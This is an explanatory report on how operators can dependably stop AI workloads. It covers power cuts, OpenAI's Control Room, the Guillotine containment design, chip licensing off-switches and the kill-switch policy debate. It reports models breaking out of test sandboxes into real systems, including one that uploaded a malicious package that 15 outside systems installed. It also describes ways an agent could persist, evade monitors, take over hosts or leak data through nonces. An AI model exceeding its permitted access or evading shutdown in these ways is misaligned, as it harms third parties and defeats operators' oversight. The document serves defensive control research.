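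In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic identified it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. An operator could similarly be wrong in believing that a server is off.

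Stopping the accelerator may not be enough. In one of the incidents, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Cutting power to the GPUs that ran the model would not have removed the package from those systems. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between models, and each run involved a single copy of the model pursuing its assigned task.

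An agent can also persist through ordinary failure recovery. Long training jobs save checkpoints, which are complete copies of their progress, so that a hardware failure doesn't waste weeks of work. If a server goes down, the software that manages the cluster may restart its jobs on other servers from the last checkpoint. It may do this even when an operator switched the server off deliberately, because it can't always distinguish that from a failure.

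An agent can continue elsewhere without copying its weights. Most agents consist of a program that sends requests to a model over a network, and the model may run on hundreds of GPUs at once. The program, its notes and the password for the model service might take up a few megabytes. If the agent has copied those to a second machine, the work can continue there, and the model service will send the requests to whichever GPU is free. The operator can then stop the work faster at the model service than at any single accelerator.

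### Stopping a job by refusing it output

OpenAI built a system that works this way after an incident in September 2026. An internal research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in its training sandbox's internet restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a monitoring system detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

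OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new system, also called Control Room, that tracks research jobs and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job first registers and receives an ID linked to an approved safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the job is safe to run. To get output from a model, the job sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the GPUs. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if a person or a monitor has stopped the job.

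The check is in the inference engine because OpenAI's researchers write many different jobs and change them often. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered job code unsuitable for critical protections, and that the inference engines have fewer and more uniform routes to control. An agent that rewrote its own job to ignore a stop instruction would still get no output from the inference engine. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system caches recent permissions, which it must do to keep up with the number of requests. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero.

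Control Room's engines need its permission to process requests, whereas an idle GPU merely has no work. Control Room would therefore have stopped the night-time job if the job's model ran through one of those engines. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the system also "fails closed", meaning that if a fault or an attacker takes the service down, the engines block all requests until it recovers. When OpenAI announced the system in November, this already applied to research on its most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

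Measured against the six claims, Control Room does best at preventing a job from blocking its own stop or restarting. It can also stop every registered part of a job across many machines, and OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the accelerators stay on and the job's own code keeps running. That code can still move files or send messages unless something else prevents it.

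The 35 seconds also start only when a person or monitor decides to act. In September, detection worked and the delay came afterwards, and Control Room should fix that delay. But detection can also fail. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the malicious package because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Even after a prompt decision, the covert channel that researchers found on the GH200 could leak about 37 KB in 35 seconds, enough for more than a thousand encryption keys.

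An operator who relies on such a system has to trust the engine's software, the host it runs on and the permission service. An agent that took over an engine's host might be able to skip the check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several further barriers around research models, including virtual machines and a network perimeter that cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers.

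### The case for cutting the power

A sceptic could object that this makes stopping an AI system sound much harder than it is. If an open circuit breaker leaves a chip with no supply voltage, the chip can't switch a transistor, however capable the model is. This doesn't depend on correct firmware or a trustworthy host.

An idle state may be enough to stop some AI workloads. A chatbot model with no tools computes only when the host sends it a request, and it cannot schedule one itself. If the host's software is sound and no requests arrive, an idle accelerator means the model isn't running. Much of the concern about sleep states applies only to agents that can run code on the host or persuade a person to do so.

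The argument depends on the operator being able to cut the power when needed. At a conference in September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said of current safety work, "It assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware." According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Ho wanted to make sure that operators could do this and argued for building kill switches into the hardware, though he did not claim that pulling the plug was impossible.

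Cutting power to a server in a data centre is also harder than pulling one plug. A DGX B300 can boot on three of its twelve power supplies, so removing one or two cables does not shut it down. Backup batteries keep servers running when the mains fails, so the operator has to break the connection between the batteries and the server. The cut also stops other customers' work, so people may hesitate to make it on uncertain evidence.

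Once the operator cuts power to a server, computation on it stops, and the workload can neither prevent this nor reverse it by itself. Cutting power does not address the files on the server's disks, its start-up settings or copies on other machines. These matter less if the operator never turns the server on again, but servers are expensive, so someone will want to reuse it.

### Requirements for a dependable stop

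To stop a workload dependably, the operator has to make sure the workload can't control what wakes the machine. The operator could cut power with a remotely switched power strip on a separate network, and keep the strip's passwords off every machine that runs workloads. Clock alarms and network wake-up can't start the server while its power is cut. The server should be set to stay off when power returns, and a person should check that setting after the workload has stopped, since the workload might have changed it. Some proposed accelerators would go further and stop running unless they keep receiving permission.

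Stopping a workload also requires clearing or locking its state. Memory chips can hold some of their data for seconds after losing power, and longer when cold, so a brief power cut might not clear them. On the disks, the operator should look for checkpoints, scheduled jobs, start-up services, saved GPU memory and stored GPU settings. Wiping the disks is the simplest way to prevent a restart from them, but it destroys evidence. An operator who wants to investigate can instead encrypt the files with a key kept elsewhere, or remove the disks and read them on another machine that can't run anything stored on them.

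The operator then needs a power meter independent of the server, because a workload that controls the host could falsify the host's own readings. Eight idle H100s together draw about 575 W, so a reading close to zero on every supply line shows that they are off. The meter would be much less useful for checking one GPU in a busy server. When the server draws 14.5 kW, a 1% error is 145 W, which is more than an H100 draws with a program open but no work running. The operator should therefore turn off the entire server before relying on the meter, or measure each card's supply.

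Finally, the server should restart the workload only after fresh authorisation, because the workload may have kept a copy of an earlier approval. The new approval could be a digital signature that names the job and the machine, includes a number that the system accepts only once, and expires after a short time. Whatever checks the signature must be outside the workload's control. The server can start from a clean copy of its software, with the network disconnected, while the operator checks that no old jobs remain.

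These requirements apply to one machine, so the operator also needs a list of every place where the workload has permission to run, and a way to find copies that are not on the list. The operator first blocks the job's model output and automatic restarts across the whole cluster, then cuts its network access, and then cuts the power. If the operator cuts the power first, the cluster's software may treat the server as broken and restart the job on another one.

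## Hardware designed to contain or stop AI workloads

Operators who want a dependable way to stop an AI workload today have to assemble it from parts designed for other jobs, such as power strips, breakers and job schedulers. Researchers have proposed hardware intended mainly to contain an AI system or shut it down. Guillotine, a containment machine proposed by Mickens and colleagues, would use separate processors to supervise a model constantly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an off-switch that would stop a chip from working unless somebody keeps renewing its licence. Neither design has a prototype.

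### Separate processors for the model and its supervisor

Guillotine runs an AI model and the hypervisor that supervises it on separate processor cores. A cloud server normally runs a customer's program and the hypervisor on the same cores, where a privilege setting in each core determines which of the two is in charge, and both leave traces in the same caches. In Guillotine, after start-up, "model cores" run only the model's code and "hypervisor cores" run only the hypervisor. Each kind has its own memory and caches. No wire connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so the model core can't read that memory, whatever its page tables contain.

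A hypervisor core has wires to a model core that let it pause the model core, read and change its registers, run it one instruction at a time, resume it or cut its power. While the model core is paused, the hypervisor core can also read and write all of its memory over a private connection. It can wipe the caches too, because Mickens and colleagues worry that a model could use them as a covert channel, storing data there to read later.

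Once the model's program is in place, the supervisor locks the model core's memory management unit so that the model can't add runnable code or change what is already there. This is meant to stop a model from rewriting itself, but the model could still run new code it wrote if the core had an interpreter, such as Python's, because an interpreter reads programs as data and carries out their instructions. An operator would therefore have to keep interpreters off the model cores as well.

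Because the supervisor never shares a core with the model, it can omit much of the software in an ordinary hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues want it to be small enough to prove correct mathematically. Researchers have done this for a few small operating-system kernels, with a great deal of work. If the supervisor fails one of its own checks, the machine shuts down completely.

Guillotine gives a "misbehaviour detector" access to the model's inputs, outputs and internal state and enforces the detector's decisions, but it doesn't include a method for recognising bad behaviour. Mickens and colleagues sketch several possible detectors, including filters for prompts and answers and methods that alter a model's calculations midway. They count the detector as part of the trusted computing base, so a model that fools it defeats Guillotine without compromising the hardware.

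### Devices behind the supervisor

A model core has no direct path to a disk, a network card or a GPU. To use one, it writes a request into a shared area of memory and interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, operates the device itself. It then puts the result in the shared area and interrupts the model core. A circuit limits the rate of interrupts so that the model can't freeze the hypervisor core by flooding it.

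Each device has its own "port", a permission that the supervisor can grant and revoke. All traffic goes through ports, so the supervisor can log, change or block it. This includes the GPU launches that bypass the operating system on an ordinary server.

A Guillotine machine identifies itself on the network with a certificate, which indicates to the computer at the other end that messages may come from a potentially dangerous model. Guillotine machines also refuse connections from each other, to keep models from working together to improve themselves. This rule would interfere with running a model too large for one server, unless a single supervisor covered all its servers.

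### Six levels of isolation

Guillotine has six settings, from normal operation to destruction.

| Level | Effect on the model | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | Uses its ports under normal supervision | |
| 2. Probation | Has restricted inputs or outputs, or extra logging | Change the setting |
| 3. Severed | Can't use any port, but its cores keep power | Restore the ports |
| 4. Offline | Cores are off, with power and network cables disconnected | Reconnect the cables |
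| 5. Decapitation | As offline, but with the cables damaged | Replace the cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machine | Not possible |

Level 3 would be the most useful to investigators, because the model can't communicate but its memory can still be examined. Level 4 also switches off the supervisor's cores, and anything in ordinary memory is lost.

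Seven administrators share control of the isolation level through a console with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores. Any three of them can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five. The supervisor's software can tighten it by itself but can never loosen it.

A model that tried to talk its way out would therefore have to persuade five of the seven people. It would also need five to prevent a shutdown, since any three can vote to tighten restrictions. The drawback is that three malicious or badly mistaken administrators can shut the system down and keep it down, because the other four are one vote short. The protection also depends on the seven deciding independently, and one persuasive message that reaches all of them could undo much of it.

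The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If either side stops receiving it, the machine goes offline. This dead-man's switch would also take the machine offline if a model somehow jammed the control wiring to avoid being shut down.

A crashed console or a loose connector would also shut the machine down, so it matters how many missed heartbeats trigger a shutdown, and Mickens and colleagues leave this open. If a heartbeat came once a second and one in a million went missing, a machine that shut down at the first miss would do so by accident about every 12 days. If it waited for three misses in a row, and the misses were unrelated, accidental shutdowns would practically disappear, and an intended shutdown would come only two seconds later. Some false alarms would remain, though, because real faults tend to last longer than a second.

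### The GPU as a device

Mickens and colleagues present Guillotine as a research direction and report no measurements. They accept that it would make models more expensive to run, so they suggest that the law require it for the most dangerous models and reduce the legal liability of companies that comply. Inspectors would check that the kill switches still work and that a model has not persuaded a technician to add new hardware.

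Guillotine's design is least settled for GPUs, which hold a large model's weights and do nearly all of its arithmetic. Guillotine treats a GPU as one more device behind a port, so pausing a model core and reading its memory would reveal little about a calculation in progress on the GPU. Some of the proposed detectors need to follow the model's computation step by step. The supervisor would then need a GPU that could also pause on command and expose its state, and Guillotine doesn't include a design for one.

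Guillotine's supervisor would also have to operate the GPU, which on current hardware means running the GPU's driver. Unless somebody builds a GPU with a much simpler interface, the driver would have to be a trusted part of Guillotine. It is far larger than anything in a small, proven supervisor, and the *GPUBreach* attack took over a host by feeding bad data to a GPU driver.

Guillotine's separate memories don't confine a program once it is running on the GPU. The GPU's own page tables restrict the memory it can access, but Rowhammer attacks have altered GPU page tables. Guillotine's lock on runnable code doesn't cover GPU programs either, because a model core would pass them through a port as data.

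Checking every request also takes time. One run of the small language model GPT-Neo 1.3B launches about 19,000 GPU programs. If the supervisor added 12 microseconds to each launch, roughly what encryption adds on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the run would take up to 0.23 seconds longer. The delay could be smaller if some of the checking overlapped with earlier GPU work, or much larger because 12 microseconds is too short to analyse an unfamiliar program. For a chatbot, the supervisor could quickly compare each program with a list that people had approved in advance. An agent that writes new GPU programs would need a slower check, and no general method can predict everything a program will do.

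### An off-switch in thousands of places

Guillotine works only if its administrators can reach the machine. Petrie's off-switch is for accelerators that may be anywhere, including stolen and smuggled ones. An "off" command can't reach a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, so Petrie's design makes the chip stop by default.

The chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each works independently, in the same way:

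1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number, known as a nonce.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
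5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

That part is small but essential. It might do additions, or send data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. Stopping a few of these parts is enough to spoil a large calculation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks to get useful work out of the chip.

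Everything outside the block can be hostile, including the host that carries the messages. Interfering with the messages can block a licence, but that only makes the chip stop sooner. Replaying an old licence fails because the nonce has changed. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences in five years. The nonces are 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches an earlier one would still be about 1 in 10²⁵.

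The blocks would take up little room. Checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Adding them would still be hard, because designers would have to fit them among circuits that already have little time to spare in each clock cycle. New chips also take years to design, and replacing the old ones takes years more.

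Sending out the nonces could also leak data. At 16 bytes each, 10,000 nonces take up 160 kB. (Petrie's estimate is about 10 kB, which would be right for several hundred blocks.) Petrie acknowledges that data centres cut off from the internet may not want to let the nonces out. They would have good reason, since nonces and encrypted data both look like random noise. A workload that controlled the exporting software could send stolen data in one exchange and the real nonces in the next, and 160 kB is enough for 5,000 encryption keys.

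### How long a licence should last

A chip keeps running until it uses up its allowance, whether the authoriser has stopped renewing its licence or the network has failed. A chip that always holds enough for three days of work can survive a three-day outage, but it can also run for three days after somebody decides to stop it. Hour-long licences would stop it within an hour, but an hour-long outage would also halt every honest customer's chips.

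Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. A period of days is reasonable for smuggled chips, which may otherwise run for years, but it is far too slow for stopping an AI system that is misbehaving now. Even OpenAI's manual shutdown in September 2026 took only about two and a half hours.

An authoriser inside the data centre could issue licences that last only a few minutes, because a cable across a building fails less often than a link to another country. But the signing key would then be in the same building as the workload, and perhaps on the same network.

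The allowance is measured in operations, and an idle chip performs almost none. A licensed accelerator that goes idle with a day's allowance therefore still has most of it a month later, and can start work again without new permission. Cutting the power prevents this. When the power returns, every allowance is zero and every nonce is new, so the chip needs new permission to resume.

Power gating could cause the same reset by accident. A security block that loses power whenever the circuits around it go to sleep also loses its allowance. Designers would have to keep the block powered or save its allowance while it is off.

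### Unauthorised people and authorised chips

Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious threat is a government that has the chips in its laboratories. An attacker might disturb the voltage so that a block skips its check, or edit the circuits with an ion beam. In most computer security, an attacker only has to succeed once. Because Petrie's design has thousands of blocks, these attacks have to succeed thousands of times on each chip, without damaging the logic right next to the security circuits.

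The reversal works only if the blocks fail independently. A flaw in a shared design or a stolen signing key would open all of them. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block. Some would replace the random number with a counter, some would use secret keys in case quantum computers break today's signatures, and some would use no cryptography.

The block without cryptography is weaker than Petrie estimates. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each nonce specifies 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain their values. After about 100 licences in five years, someone who recorded them all might know half of the secret. Petrie calculates that guessing the 25 or so unknown bits would take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second.

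But if each attempt comes with a new nonce, some nonces will select mostly bits that the attacker already knows. On average, the attacker has a 1/2 chance of knowing a bit and a further 1/4 chance of guessing it correctly. The chance of getting all 50 right is therefore (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million, so success would take about 20 days at the same rate. An easy fix is to use 100,000 secret bits instead of 10,000. The attacker would then know only 5% of them, and the odds would fall to about 1 in 10¹⁴.

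An AI system running on a licensed chip doesn't need any of these attacks, because the licence lets the chip work without restricting what it computes. A misbehaving agent therefore has the same permission as the job it was given. The off-switch helps only when somebody notices the problem and withholds the next licence.

At that point it has an advantage over software controls, because an agent that had taken over the host, the driver and the management controller still couldn't sign a licence. The agent might instead try to deceive or break into the authoriser, which would be easier if renewals were automatic. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or jobs, but gives no design for this.

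### Licensing through firmware

Security blocks need new chips, but an earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), describes a simpler version that chips already in use could receive as a firmware update. The firmware checks for a signed licence that names the chip and a number of clock cycles. It records the licence as used, counts down the cycles as the chip runs, and halts the chip when the count reaches zero.

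The example licence is for 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at 1,980 MHz with a program open, so the licence lasts just under six days. With no program open, the clock drops to 345 MHz and the same licence would last more than a month, assuming the firmware counts this clock.

Petrie thought a proof of concept would take three months and that deployment was possible within a year. The chip needs signature checks on its firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three.

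But the secure memory may be very small. If it has room to record only 100 used licences, each one must last about 18 days to cover five years. The licences also contain no fresh random number from the chip, so an owner could save them up and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing more. To address this, Petrie proposes making owners prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

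The two designs differ most in what an attacker has to defeat. The firmware version has one program, one meter and one halting mechanism. If the manufacturer signs a release with a serious bug, an attacker whose chips have not moved past that release can keep them on it and exploit the bug indefinitely. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could also work, and hopes they would be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes firmware that disables chips in unauthorised places, likewise presents this as a way to reduce smuggling, not as perfect security.

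### Breakers, relays and network cables

A circuit breaker is crude compared with these designs, but it works very well. A relay, which is a switch operated by an electrical signal, can do the same job remotely and can also serve as a dead-man's switch. In a normally open relay, a spring holds the contacts apart and a current through a coil pulls them together. The server has power only while that current flows, so it turns off if the controller fails or somebody cuts the controller's wire.

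Such a relay costs little and contains no firmware, but the workload must have no access to whatever supplies the coil current. The relay's contacts can weld together under heavy current, so the operator has to test it periodically by cutting the power.

Removing the network cables stops communication but leaves the model running, which helps if the operator wants to examine it. Guillotine's level 3 does much the same thing electronically. But every cable has to be removed, and a server may have several network cards as well as a separate port for its management controller.

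| Measure | Time to stop | How to restart | Main cost | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillotine's forced pause | Not measured, probably very short | Five of seven administrators agree | New processors and slower use of devices | The supervisor and its chips, and a detector or three administrators |
| Embedded off-switch | Up to the length of the licence, probably days | A new licence | About 0.5% of the chip, and years of design work | The authoriser's key, the block designs and the factory |
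| Firmware licence | Up to the length of the licence, perhaps weeks | A new licence | Months of programming | The manufacturer's key and firmware, the regulator's key, and the chip's secure memory |
| Breaker or relay | Under a second | Close the switch | Everything on the circuit stops | The switch, the wiring and whoever controls it |
| Removed network cables | Immediate for communication, none for computing | Plug them back in | No remote access | A complete list of the machine's connections |

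For an operator on site at its own data centre, the breaker is the best of these options because it is fast and cheap and requires the least trust. Licensing makes sense for an authority that can't reach the breaker or doesn't trust the people on site. Only Guillotine's pause can stop a model in the middle of its work and preserve its state for inspection. It would be worth paying for if someone could extend it to GPUs.

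### When the wrong machine stops

Any mechanism that can stop a dangerous workload can also stop a harmless one, through a fault or an attack. Petrie's design has 10,000 blocks on every chip, and any of them could fail. If one dead block is enough to spoil a chip's calculations, keeping 99% of chips working for their full lives requires each block's chance of failure to be no more than about one in a million. Chip makers do achieve very low failure rates, and they often include spare circuits, but too many spares would make the off-switch easier to defeat.

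The authoriser's key is a more serious weakness. Someone who stole it could license any chip, and destroying every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Keeping backups in several places makes the key harder to destroy but easier to steal. Petrie proposes requiring several organisations to sign each licence together and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures limit the damage from one theft, but they don't help if the organisations themselves misuse their power, for instance by cutting off a rival country's hospitals.

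### The dispute over kill switches

NVIDIA made this kind of objection publicly in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, after some American politicians had proposed built-in controls for its chips. The company stated that its GPUs have no kill switches and should never have them. It noted that they are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and argued that a switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers would find. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

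NVIDIA's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to read messages encrypted with the chip. Researchers found flaws in the system, and the project failed.

The argument is convincing against a secret command that one organisation can send to every chip. The MegaRAC flaw in management controllers, which could let attackers trap servers in endless reboots, shows how such a command could be misused. But remote off-switches already exist in NVIDIA's own servers, which have management controllers that can turn them off, and few people think removing the controllers would make the servers safer. NVIDIA's complaint is about switches outside the owner's control, so it applies fully to Petrie's licences, which are designed to override the owner, and hardly at all to Guillotine or a relay that the operator installs.

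Much of the public argument has been about the Chip Security Act, a US bill to prevent the smuggling of AI chips to China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that attackers could use the bill's security mechanisms to disable chips, possibly causing deaths. It also interpreted one clause of the 2025 Senate bill as a plan for a kill switch, but the clause would only require the government to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

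Supporters reply that the bill is meant to locate chips, not disable them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that a chip could answer a signal sent from a known location, and the delay would show where the chip is to within about 50 miles. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 50-mile error corresponds to less than a millisecond of round-trip delay. The software could not slow the chip down or turn it off. This is a good defence of location checks but not of kill switches, which the Action Fund also opposes.

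Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version of the bill that its House sponsor filed in June 2026, states that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch. The Action Fund overstates this when it claims that the bill forbids kill switches, since officials may still be free to require them. The bill's main requirement, however, covers only ways to verify whether a chip is where it should be, and it allows inspections and sworn statements as alternatives to location signals. The bill doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't help an American operator contain an AI system.

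The bill is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the defence bill's final text or voted on it.

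NVIDIA has also moved towards tracking chips, though not kill switches. CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that the company announced on 30 November that some cloud companies outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies where their chips are.

Congress may next debate an off-switch for advanced chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online.
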